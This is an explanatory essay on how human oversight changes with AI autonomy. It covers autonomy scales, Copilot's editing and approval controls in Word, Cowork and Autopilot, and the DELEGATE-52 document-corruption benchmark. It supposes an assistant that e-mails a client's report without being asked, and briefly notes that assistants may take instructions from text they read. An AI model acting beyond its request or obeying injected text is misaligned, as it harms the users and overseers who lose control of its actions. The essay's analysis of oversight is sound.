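# From Word Add-ins to Robots and Trading Systems: How Human Oversight Changes with AI Autonomy

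## What separates an assistive tool from an autonomous agent

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people direct an AI system, check what it does and stop it when it goes wrong. The amount and kind of oversight a system needs depend heavily on whether it only offers material to a person or acts by itself. An assistive tool produces suggestions or drafts when someone asks for them and leaves every consequential action to that person. An agent pursues a goal by taking actions in its environment, such as editing files, moving a mechanical arm or placing orders on an exchange. The distinction applies to whole systems rather than to the models inside them, because a developer can build either kind of system with the same general-purpose model (one usable for many tasks, like the large language models behind chatbots).

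Suppose an account manager has a client's report open in a word processor and types "Make the summary clearer." In one product, the model shows a new paragraph in a side panel, and the file doesn't change until she pastes the paragraph in. In another, the model edits the file directly, replacing the old summary. In a third, the model edits the file and then e-mails the report to the client, which she didn't ask for. Her request is the same each time, and the model may well be too. But she can read and ignore a bad paragraph in the side panel within seconds. If the model has edited the file, she has to spot what changed before she can reverse it. Once the e-mail has been sent, she can only write to the client again.

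"Agent" has no agreed definition, so it is unclear which of these products count as agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires language models that direct their own processes and tool use. A fixed pipeline that files expense claims overnight would arguably meet the first definition but not the second. The paper also cites work by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do, and some misjudged when they had to take over from it. Some hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

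### Agency, autonomy and capability

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish autonomy from agency, which much of the literature treats as the same thing. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They concede that a machine may have no true intentions, and they use "intention" to mean whatever prompts an action. In practice, then, an agent's agency is the range of actions that its tools and access allow.

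An agent can have high autonomy and low agency, or the reverse. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, which gives it low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

The account manager's three products fit this scheme fairly well. The product that rewrites the file has more agency than the side panel because its model can write to the document. The e-mailing product has still more agency, because it can access her mail account, and much more autonomy, because it sends messages without asking. A fourth product with the same access to her mail could prepare the message and wait for her to press Send. It would have as much agency as the e-mailing product but far less autonomy.

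A further property is capability, or how well the system performs its tasks, which is what benchmarks usually measure. Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can hold the model, the tools and the environment fixed and still choose how much autonomy to grant. For example, a very capable agent can be made to check with its user before every action, while a mediocre one can be left to run unattended on a narrow job. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, makes this choice explicit. Each AutoGen agent has a setting for human input with three values. On "always", the agent seeks a person's input after every step. On "terminate", it consults the person only about ending the run, and on "never", it does not wait for anyone. Even on "always", a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent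 carry on after a delay.

The line between tool and agent is less clear when we try to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement until it passes a threshold of success. The least involvement that suffices determines its level of autonomy. But a better model will pass with less help, so this procedure measures capability as well as design. It shows how little supervision an agent needs to succeed at those tasks, but a developer may have granted it much more or much less freedom than the result suggests. For oversight, the design matters first, meaning what the system may do without asking and what its access lets it reach.

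### The older scales of automation

Engineers faced the same problem with undersea machines decades before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a person at the surface might control underwater vehicles and their manipulators as computers took over more of the work. Their MIT laboratory was interested in what they called supervisory control, in which the machine runs by itself for short stretches while a person monitors it and occasionally intervenes or reprograms it. One of the lab's experimental arms could run a stored program to take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box. The operator could halt the arm with a stop button or take back control by pulling on the stick.

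The lasting product of the 1978 report is a ladder of ten levels. Engineers mostly know it in the restated form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
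4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. It chooses and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 1 to 4 describe unaided work and assistive tools. The division between assistive tools and autonomous agents falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 upward the machine always acts first, and the levels differ only in what the person learns about the action. How useful that knowledge is depends on whether the person can still undo the action, which the scale leaves out.

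Most of the ladder concerns choosing and acting. Parasuraman and colleagues also included the work that comes before a choice, splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can set the level of automation separately at each stage, so a system is described by four levels instead of one.

A program that reads every contract in a company's archive and flags conflicting clauses automates information acquisition and analysis almost completely, but a lawyer still decides what to change and makes the changes. When a trader decides to sell a large block of shares and gives the order to software that splits it up and sells the pieces over an afternoon, the software carries out nearly all of the action, but the decision is the trader's. Calling both systems "half automated" would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone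 decide how to oversee them, because they fail in different ways. The contract program may miss a clause, which the lawyer cannot discover from its output, so the archive needs spot checks. The trading software may sell too fast or fail to stop, so it needs a limit on its rate of selling.

Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing them. The lawyer who used to read contracts now reviews flags, a different task that she may do less well.

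### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, each defined by the user's role while the agent works. To keep the comparison fair, they use the same model, tools and request at every level. In that request, the user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At the lowest level, the user is an **operator**. She plans the research herself and uses the agent for parts of it. It suggests search queries when she opens a browser, summarises a report when she clicks a button and completes lines of code when she starts working on a dataset. It may suggest an idea unprompted, but it does not act on it until she approves. Most people would call this an assistive tool, although Feng and colleagues count it as an agent with very little autonomy.

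A **collaborator** shares the planning and the work. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. She might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis for herself. She can change anything the agent writes and take over its work at any point, for instance if it starts inventing references. The product therefore needs to let the user and the agent hand control to each other and give them a shared view of progress.

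As a **consultant**, the user provides expertise and preferences when the agent requests them, while the agent plans and does most of the work over a long period. She can comment, ask for changes and pause the agent. She may be unable to edit its output or take over, in which case she can correct it only by message, and the result depends on how the agent handles that message.

An **approver** hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs something such as a password, or is about to do something consequential. She can specify beforehand which actions require her consent. Feng and colleagues use the format of the final report to show how an approver differs from a consultant. The agent might ask a consultant what format she wants, but with an approver it picks a bullet-pointed document and asks her to confirm.

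At the top level, the user is an **observer** who can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for closed environments, where the agent's mistakes cannot affect the outside world, and for problems so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse.

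Each higher level gives the user coarser control over corrections. The collaborator can fix a sentence, the consultant can ask for a fix, the approver can say yes or no, and the observer can only stop the agent altogether. The approver's position is less safe than it looks because, as Feng and colleagues note, someone has to decide which actions are consequential. If the user lists them, the list covers only what she foresaw. The account manager, who wanted only a clearer summary, would probably not have thought to forbid e-mailing the client. If the agent decides, the safeguard is only as reliable as the agent's judgement. A bored approver may also click yes to everything.

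These labels describe a product as configured on a certain date. Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at the operator level based on public releases up to June 2025, and Microsoft has since let Copilot edit Word documents directly.

### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents and risk frameworks more often use coarser terms. With a human *in the loop*, an action goes ahead only after a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. With the human *out of the loop* (some writers say "off"), nobody supervises in real time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scheme for companies to sort their own agents by risk, scores these three arrangements as low, medium and high.

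The five roles correspond only loosely to being in, on or out of the loop. An operator is in the loop. An approver is in the loop for actions that need her approval and at best on the loop for the rest. An observer is on the loop if she watches a live display, ready to intervene, and out of it if she reads the log the next morning, even though the software is the same.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation had been creating more and more jobs in which operators had very high responsibility and very little to do. A person on the loop has to stay alert for hours in order to intervene for a few seconds. Assigning a supervisor to a system is therefore weak evidence that anyone would notice a fault.

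Operating without a human is sometimes acceptable. The rules for the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, forbade human involvement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those they found. They also found eighteen real flaws that nobody had known about. A wrong patch in a competition lowers a score, but the same patch installed without review on a hospital's servers could take them down, even though the level of autonomy is the same.

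### What a single scale leaves out

The main objection to ranking systems by autonomy alone is that two agents can sit on the same level while one works a thousand times faster or does damage that nobody can repair. Cihon and colleagues run into a version of this problem when they try to score real software. They ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several ways of retrieving information is more autonomous than one that seeks approval after every mouse click. They suggest the answer might depend on what kinds of action come before the approval, and I think they concede most of the objection by saying so.

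One method divides autonomy into impact and oversight. Impact covers the actions a system can take and the environment it takes them in. Oversight covers how the system consults people and whether anyone can see what it is doing. Three researchers applied the method to the source code of ten applications built on AutoGen. Eight could execute code, which permits more or less arbitrary actions, and seven never consulted a user at the points the researchers scored. The sample is small, and the difficulty of scoring may be more telling than these counts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the raters' agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on what actions a system could take, even though they could read the code.

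Liu and colleagues deal with the objection by keeping the five levels from Feng and colleagues and adding twelve dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3. These include the authority to act (from read-only up to executing transactions), reversibility, and what they call blast radius, the number of people a failure would reach. An agent that scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on reversibility averages 14/12, or about 1.17, which is well within the low-risk band. The framework nevertheless puts it in the highest tier, because a single 3 is enough. This seems right to me for irreversible actions, although such a strict rule will also put many harmless systems in that tier. Oddly, speed is not one of the dimensions. Real-time decision-making appears only on a supplementary checklist that does not affect the tier. Ghanem's framework, written for software security, includes time-criticality as one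 of its five criteria, along with consequence, reversibility, verifiability and exposure to attackers.

The scales are still useful. The five roles describe well what a user can do to correct an agent, which a product designer needs to know. But they are little help in judging how bad an error would be or how long anyone would have to catch it. Feng and colleagues give an example of why the level alone is not enough: an agent that can earn money by itself and one that can do so after one easy click of approval pose similar risks, even though their levels differ.

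### Four questions and a condition on time

Four questions are more useful than a level of autonomy for comparing a word processor with a robot or a trading program: what the system can change, how fast it changes it, whether someone can undo the change, and whether a person can see it happening. The first question is about agency, and the answer depends on the system's permissions and physical reach. For the last, it is easy to overestimate how much a person can see. Cihon and colleagues point out that logs may help a developer find a bug without giving the end user a meaningful view of what the agent is doing.

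Together the answers determine whether human intervention is possible at all. Call the time available to intervene $T$: the time between the start of a wrong action and the point at which its harm can no longer be prevented or undone. A person can help only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since someone with plenty of time can still make the wrong decision. It still rules out many arrangements that seem fine in theory. The numbers in the three examples below are invented to show the arithmetic.

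Suppose a model edits a document on Monday, changing a figure in a client's report that goes out on Friday. The word processor keeps old versions, so $T$ is about four days, and restoring the figure takes seconds. Whether harm is prevented depends almost entirely on $t_{\text{notice}}$. If the product marks the change, the account manager may see it within a minute. If it changes the page silently and she has no reason to reread that paragraph, she won't notice before Friday, and a slow, fully reversible action still causes harm.

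A robot arm moving at half a metre per second toward a hand 20 centimetres away will reach it in $T$ = 0.4 seconds. A supervisor who needs one second to see the danger, decide to act and press a stop button will be 0.6 seconds too late, however attentive she is. Slowing the arm to a tenth of a metre per second increases $T$ to two seconds, so she could prevent the collision, provided the arm stops promptly. If a sensor halted the arm whenever a hand came near, stopping it would no longer depend on her reaction time.

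A faulty trading program sends 40 orders a second, and each can execute before anyone reads it. A completed trade is hard to reverse; usually the firm can only trade the other way at the new price. No one can catch individual orders, so the realistic aim is to stop the program before it sends more wrong orders than the firm can absorb. If the firm can absorb 2,000, the time available to stop the program, $T$, is 50 seconds. A team that takes three minutes to find the cause and shut the program down will have let through 7,200.

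Approving each order in advance would remove the need to react quickly, since no order would go through until someone approved it. But at three seconds per check, 40 orders a second would keep 120 people constantly busy, and it is doubtful that they would still be reading carefully by the afternoon. A pre-set limit that blocks every order after the first 2,000 avoids these checks, but someone has to choose a sensible number beforehand and make sure the program cannot get around it.

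## Copilot in Microsoft Word: from suggestions to direct edits

Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's Office programs, began in Word as an assistive tool that answered questions and drafted text. It now works more like an agent, and since 22 April 2026 it has edited the open file by default. How easily users can notice a bad edit depends on a few controls that Microsoft keeps revising.

### How an add-in reaches a document

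Other companies can also put AI into Word by writing an add-in, a web page that appears in a pane beside the document. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and security for Office Add-ins*, the page runs in a separate process from Word. To read or change the text, it has to call Word's programming interface, a fixed set of JavaScript commands. A runtime program translates each call into one of Word's own operations.

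Suppose the account manager installs an add-in that looks for jargon. When she clicks a button in the pane, the add-in makes one call to get the text she has selected, passes it to a language model and shows her the model's answer. To put the new wording into her report as well, the add-in must make a second call, which writes to the document.

The developer has to declare in advance which kinds of call the add-in needs, in a file called the manifest. Microsoft's *Requesting permissions for API use in content and task pane add-ins* sets out five levels:

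| Declared level | What it lets the add-in do |
|---|---|
| Restricted | Keep its own settings and check which view is active, without reading the text |
| Read document | Read the selected text or the whole text |
| Read all document | Also read the file's underlying code, which can include comments, links and revisions |
| Write document | Write to the document without reading it |
| Read/write document | All of the above, and respond to events in the document |

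Unlike "read document", the "read all document" permission lets an add-in see a document's revisions and comments. In a contract, the revisions can contain a price that the firm deleted before it settled on a higher one, and the comments may explain why. Microsoft advises developers to request the lowest permission level that their add-in needs.

These levels limit an add-in's agency but do little to limit its autonomy, since an add-in that waits for a click before each change can declare the same level as one that rewrites the page immediately. Microsoft has separately moved to stop add-ins from opening their own pane unless the user takes an action such as clicking a button. The levels also apply only to the document, so they don't restrict what a developer does with the text after the add-in has read it.

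Microsoft's Copilot differs from a third-party add-in mainly in its access, and less in its underlying model. The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot in Word can now track changes and manage comments* mentions a Word plugin that Anthropic built on its Claude chatbot. Copilot users can also choose Claude, according to Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word*, so people may use Claude models to work on a report with either tool.

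An add-in's declared permissions cover the open document. Copilot can also draw on the user's other files, emails and meetings, through a layer Microsoft calls Work IQ, if the user's licence and employer's settings allow it. But in Word's editing mode, Copilot can change only the open document, and it can't create new files or connect to outside tools. It is therefore most likely to go wrong by making a bad change to that document or by adding something from the user's mailbox that doesn't belong in it.

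### From answering to editing

Microsoft says Copilot was limited at first because the models of the time were not good enough to operate Word's commands. It describes the early Copilot as a "passive partner" that could answer questions but did badly when asked to change the document.

Microsoft's *Vibe working* (2025) introduced Agent Mode on 29 September. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. In Agent Mode, a user typed a goal into the chat pane and Copilot carried out a series of edits. The user could give further directions along the way and read a summary of the changes afterwards. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Bringing “Vibe Working” to Office Apps* reported that the feature at first worked only in the web version of Word, for personal and family subscribers and for companies in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access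 programme.

The release of 22 April 2026 made direct editing the default for business customers with a Copilot subscription and for buyers of the Premium consumer plan. Microsoft has since renamed the feature "Edit with Copilot". Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Actually Do the Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint* says that the name has changed too often and that the setting appeared as "Allow editing" in the Office programs. Under the alternative setting, "Chat only", Copilot replies in the pane without changing the document.

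This default matters more than the name. If the account manager opens the pane and types "Make the summary clearer", Copilot now changes her file. If she wants to read a new paragraph and decide whether to paste it in, as before, she has to know that "Chat only" exists and select it first.

Microsoft published usage figures with the April release, based on about a month of data. In Word, the number of tries per user per week rose 52 per cent, the thumbs-up rate rose 21 per cent, and retention of new users rose 11 per cent. These figures measure use and approval, not accuracy. The rise in tries could partly be due to users repeating requests after failed edits, and users can give a thumbs-up to a well-written paragraph before anyone notices a wrong figure in it. Microsoft also gave no starting values, so the thumbs-up rate could have risen from 10 to 12.1 per cent or from 50 to 60.5 per cent.

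The figures are decent evidence that people preferred the new version and asked it to do more, which means more edits to check. Microsoft warns in *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Word* that Copilot cannot evaluate accuracy and tells users to verify whatever it creates. Office Watch doubts Microsoft's claim that multi-step editing is now reliable and suggests starting with work that is easy to check, such as a reformatted report, before trusting Copilot with the formulas in a financial model. Measuring damage to documents takes a different kind of test, such as DELEGATE-52, which examines what happens to them when people delegate the editing.

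### What each control lets a reviewer see

Suppose the account manager asks Copilot to shorten her report's summary and update the revenue figure using a recent e-mail. While Copilot works, the pane lists its steps, like a to-do list with items ticked off. She can see that it has reached the summary, and she may notice if it starts on a section she never mentioned. But she cannot tell from a progress message such as "updating the revenue figure" whether the new number is right.

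When Copilot edits a document directly, its changes appear in the text. If the user has not set Word to mark changes, she sees only the new version and has to compare it with the old one from memory. She will probably notice a clumsy sentence, but she probably won't notice that a qualification such as "before tax" is missing, because the sentence reads well without it.

Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* warns users to be careful with sensitive or shared files, because Copilot changes them directly, and suggests undo as one remedy. Undo works well when a user dislikes an edit she has just seen, but it does little to help her find one she missed. If she has typed three paragraphs since the edit, stepping back to it also removes those paragraphs.

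**Version history.** According to the same guidance, users can view earlier versions at any time. By comparing an older version with the current one, she can find a deletion that left no trace on the page, even several days later. This is the most complete record she has, but she has to suspect a problem before she checks it. In the time condition, version history lengthens $T$ but does not shorten $t_{\text{notice}}$.

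**Track Changes**, a long-standing feature of Word, marks insertions and deletions on the page for the reviewer to accept or reject. It shortens $t_{\text{notice}}$ more than any other control. If it is on when Copilot starts editing, it marks Copilot's edits the same way as a colleague's. The marks are more useful when they are fine-grained. If an editor replaces a whole paragraph, the reviewer sees one block struck out and another inserted, and has to compare the two by eye. With marks on single words, she can see at once that "4.2 million" has become "4.7 million", but she still has to open the e-mail to find out which number is correct.

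Microsoft has published conflicting accounts of whether Copilot can turn on Track Changes. In September 2026, its support page still said that Copilot respects the setting but cannot turn it on or off, and cannot accept or reject tracked changes. Yet *Copilot in Word* (Hendrich, 2026) had announced on 8 April that users could now turn it on from Copilot, in a preview on Windows, and gave a sample prompt that begins with that request. Microsoft's *MC1384426* (2026), a notice to administrators, scheduled the general release to Copilot users on Windows and Mac for between early June and early July.

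The support page may be out of date. It also says that Copilot can't add or modify comments, another feature Hendrich announced in April. Both announcements describe changes as visible "by default", but it isn't clear whether this means that tracking starts without a request. A user who turns on Track Changes before asking for an edit will see the changes marked, whether the support page or the announcements are correct.

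The limit on accepting changes is worth keeping if it still holds, because it leaves the decision on each marked edit to a person. Another of Hendrich's sample prompts asks Copilot to write a short review summary of the unresolved changes and comments at the top. This saves time in a long contract, but a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss any change Copilot left out.

The support page also warns that Copilot may delete a comment if it edits the paragraph the comment is attached to. If a colleague has written "Finance must confirm this number" beside the revenue figure, an edit to the paragraph could remove both the figure and the warning.

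Copilot's edits are more tightly controlled when it uses Work IQ in a shared document. It first shows its suggested changes in the chat and adds them to the document only after the user has reviewed and confirmed them. *Welcome to Copilot in Word* describes the preview more broadly, as applying to changes in shared documents, and doesn't mention Work IQ.

The preview exists because undoing an edit does not reverse a disclosure. Suppose Copilot takes the revenue figure from an e-mail that also discusses a colleague's salary, and adds both to a report that eight people have open. The account manager can delete the sentence within seconds, but someone may have already read it. $T$ is close to zero, so the check has to come before the edit. On the ten-level ladder, the preview puts Copilot at level 5, where the machine acts only with approval. Its ordinary edits are closer to level 7, where it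 acts and then informs the user.

The preview lets her read the proposed wording and consider whether her colleagues should see it. Microsoft designed it to prevent accidental sharing, so it protects accuracy only incidentally. If she hasn't shared the report, Copilot edits it without a preview and can insert a wrong figure before she has checked it.

### Word Agent, Cowork and Autopilot

Microsoft sells several other forms of Copilot that can create or edit Word documents, and they differ in how long they work alone and what they do before checking with the user.

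Word Agent works in the Copilot chat instead of in an open file. It researches, structures and formats a long document, such as a policy paper, while the user refines the draft through conversation and can then open it in Word. Microsoft's *RM543420* (2025), an entry in the company's product roadmap, dates the preview to November 2025 and the general release to February 2026. Since Word Agent starts a new draft, it has no existing text to damage. The user is also likely to read all of the draft, because she wrote none of it. She may still miss an invented fact, but she doesn't have to look for unnoticed changes to her own text.

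Copilot Cowork carries out whole tasks across Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software suite. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork lists sending e-mail, scheduling meetings, creating documents, posting in the Teams chat program and managing files. Cowork breaks a request into steps and shows each one in the conversation, where the user can interrupt, redirect or pause it.

Cowork asks for permission before taking what Microsoft calls sensitive actions. Microsoft's *Cowork responsible AI FAQ* gives sending an e-mail, posting in Teams and modifying a file as examples. Before an e-mail is sent, the user sees a preview and can press Send or Cancel. Cowork also labels medium-risk and high-risk actions with their risk level. Copilot inside Word does not ask before modifying a file, plausibly because someone working in Word can see the page, while someone who has delegated a task to Cowork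 may never open the file.

The approval button has a second option, "Don't ask again". According to Microsoft's *Use Cowork*, this option approves the action and skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation. If the account manager is sending updates to twelve clients, she might read the first message, choose this option and let the other eleven go out unread. Microsoft says Cowork never performs a sensitive action without explicit consent, but that is true of the eleven messages only if her consent to the first counts as consent to the rest. Even without this option, the protection depends on how carefully people read approval prompts.

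Cowork can also start tasks with no one present, through automations that run on a schedule or when a certain event occurs (Microsoft, 2026). If the usual approvals apply, a task that starts at six in the morning and needs to send an e-mail must wait until the user arrives to approve it. In November, Microsoft (2026) added an option to split a complex request among several models running in parallel, which probably makes the steps harder for one person to follow as they happen.

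*Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) announced on 17 November that Autopilot, the agent that goes furthest, was beginning to reach Frontier customers. It runs in the cloud around the clock, with its own account, mailbox and remote computer, and keeps working after the user switches off her laptop. It can watch Teams channels, follow up on e-mails and work on moving a project forward for weeks. ETN's Finnish news report *Microsoft antaa AI-agentille oman tietokoneen ja muistin* says that Microsoft earlier called the product Scout and that the agent can contact other people by itself to get updates.

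During set-up, Autopilot reads the past 30 days of e-mails, meetings, chats and files that the user can access, but it sends and changes nothing, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026). It then proposes a plan and starts work once she approves it. After that, it contacts her mainly when it needs a decision. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Autopilot collects receipts from the user's inbox, fills in an expense form in a web browser and checks with her before submitting it. She would see the completed form but not the choices behind it, such as which receipts Autopilot left out.

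A user can require confirmation before important actions, but her employer's administrators can also set whether Autopilot's actions are approved automatically. On the five-role scale, she is an approver when confirmation prompts are on and close to an observer when approval is automatic.

Administrators also have controls that don't depend on anyone reading a prompt. Each Autopilot has its own identity in the company's directory, so security staff can trace its actions separately from its owner's. Administrators can restrict what it can access or cut off its access altogether. These limits matter alongside user review because an assistant may mistake text it reads for instructions.

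Microsoft charges for Autopilot in credits, and administrators can also limit spending in advance by capping how many each user consumes. Mynavi News reports Microsoft's estimates that a month of 20 working days takes 5,000 to 10,000 credits for light work such as sorting e-mail, and more than 40,000 for an agent that handles several jobs all day. When Autopilot reaches the cap, it stops both its automated tasks and its monitoring.

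The cap limits costs well but harm only loosely, since one mistaken e-mail to a supplier would use very little of the allowance. Stopping the agent can also cause problems. At 40,000 credits a month, an agent uses 2,000 per working day, so a cap of 25,000 would halt it during the thirteenth working day. If the account manager had been relying on it to watch for a contract deadline on the fifteenth, someone would have to know that it had stopped and take over.

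## DELEGATE-52: what happens to documents when editing is delegated

When the account manager hands over a whole report, she relies on the system to leave alone everything she didn't ask it to change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, tests how far she can rely on that. It introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that simulates a long series of edits with nobody checking the file in between. The benchmark tests language models directly, so its scores do not describe Copilot or any other finished product.

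The benchmark covers 52 professional domains, from accounting and Python code to crystallography, recipes and sheet music. It has 310 work environments, about six for each domain. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), a set of editing tasks, and some "distractor" files, which cover related subjects but aren't needed for the tasks.

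### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

To grade an edited document, a researcher would normally need a correct version to compare it with, and producing correct versions for 52 professions would take a lot of expert time. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. One of their examples uses the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category.
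2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

A perfect model would return every entry intact. Each instruction counts as one interaction, so splitting the ledger and merging it again takes two, which form one round trip. Other round trips convert the ledger's amounts to euros and back, for example, or change its file format. The main test chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Each round trip starts from whatever the previous one left, so an entry that disappears in the first merge will usually stay lost.

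The reconstruction score after $k$ interactions is

$$RS@k(s) = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

where $s$ is the original document, $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version that comes back after $k/2$ round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, which the paper reports as a percentage. The team wrote a separate comparison program for each domain so that the score would follow meaning instead of wording. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40 per cent each and the tips for 20. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms has no effect.

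A model that ignored both instructions and returned the ledger untouched would score 100. To check for this, the team had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. In 93.8 per cent of them, the model under test had attempted all or part of the instruction. But 16.7 per cent were only partial attempts, and a simplified edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### What survived 20 interactions

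Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, and these three kept the most:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

On average, these three lost 25 per cent of their score after 20 interactions, and all 19 together lost about half. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* misreads this result when it reports that the top systems corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time". The 25 per cent is the total drop in score, which doesn't directly measure how often an edit went wrong.

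The team called a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scored at least 98 per cent after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain where most models passed, with 17 of the 19 preserving the code almost perfectly. Models generally did better with repetitive, structured files than with ordinary prose. The paper connects this to training, since developers can check a model's answers automatically in fields such as programming. A client report is mostly prose, so the Python result gives the account manager little reason to trust a model with one.

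Longer documents scored lower. GPT 5.4 edited versions of the same documents at different lengths, in five domains. After two interactions, the score was 97.3 for documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1 for those of 10,000. After 20, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9, so the gap grew from about 7 points to more than 31.

Distractor files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions but by 6.3 after 20, to 77.8. So when an assistant searches a user's mail and files, retrieving too much may do no visible harm at first.

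The most surprising result is that all four GPT models tested with tools did worse than they had without them, by about 6 points on average after 20 interactions. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. In the main test, which had no tools, the model read all the files at once and wrote out complete new versions, so it could introduce a mistake while copying a line it had no reason to touch. The tools let the models read, write and delete files and run Python code, so in principle they could change one line and leave the rest alone. One reason they did worse is that they often wrote out whole files anyway. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for 45 per cent of its edits, and the older GPT 4.1 for only 10 per cent.

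Long inputs may be another reason. In IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on*, the engineer Mihai Criveti calls the findings unsurprising and says many models start to struggle at around 10,000 tokens. He is chief architect of an IBM product for coordinating agents, so he has an interest in the view that models need supporting software. The tool runs did use two to five times as much input. However, models with tools could leave the distractor files unopened, and they opened only about a fifth of them, which should have given the tool runs an advantage.

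### How the losses add up

It is tempting to take the score after one round trip and compound it like interest. If every round trip kept 96.8 per cent of what it received, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's first one did, ten would leave

$$0.968^{10} \approx 0.72$$

or 72 per cent. Gemini measured 80.9. The same calculation gives about 55 per cent for Claude 4.6 Opus and 56 for GPT 5.4, which measured 73.1 and 71.5. So the losses accumulate, but more slowly than a constant rate implies.

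For Gemini, nearly all of the difference comes from the later round trips. After six, its measured score was 83.9 per cent, close to the 82.3 per cent that a constant rate of loss would give. Four more round trips at that rate would have lowered the score to about 74 per cent, but it fell by only 3 points.

The most likely explanation is that the edits had started to repeat. The benchmark has 2,125 editing tasks for its 310 environments, just under seven each, so a typical series of ten round trips runs out of new edits after the seventh. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues had models repeat a single edit and its inverse ten times. GPT 5.4 kept more than 87 per cent of the content, against 66.9 per cent on the same environments when the edits varied. A model that has already split and merged a ledger seems to do little further damage by doing it again. A real user who asks for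 ten different edits would benefit less from this effect, and the researchers conjecture that ten different tasks per environment would have produced larger losses.

The average also falls more slowly when damage is concentrated in some documents than when every document loses content at the same rate. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that half of all documents never lose anything and the other half keep 93.6 per cent of their content on each round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8 per cent, the same as Gemini's. After ten, the other half is down to 51.6 per cent and the average is 75.8 per cent, compared with 72 per cent if every document had kept 96.8 per cent on each round trip.

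The decline slows but doesn't stop. When the team extended the test to 100 interactions by repeating the existing edits, GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7 and was still losing content. Scores after the first round trip also don't reliably predict which model will do better over a longer run. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

### Which mistakes a reviewer would notice

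Laban and colleagues define a critical error as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, critical errors accounted for 86 per cent of all points lost, yet only 38 per cent of its runs (each a series of ten round trips) contained any. They lowered the score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs, or about 50 points per run that had at least one. Most documents therefore had fairly small losses, while a large minority lost around half their score, so the final score of 81 does not mean that a typical document lost a fifth of its content.

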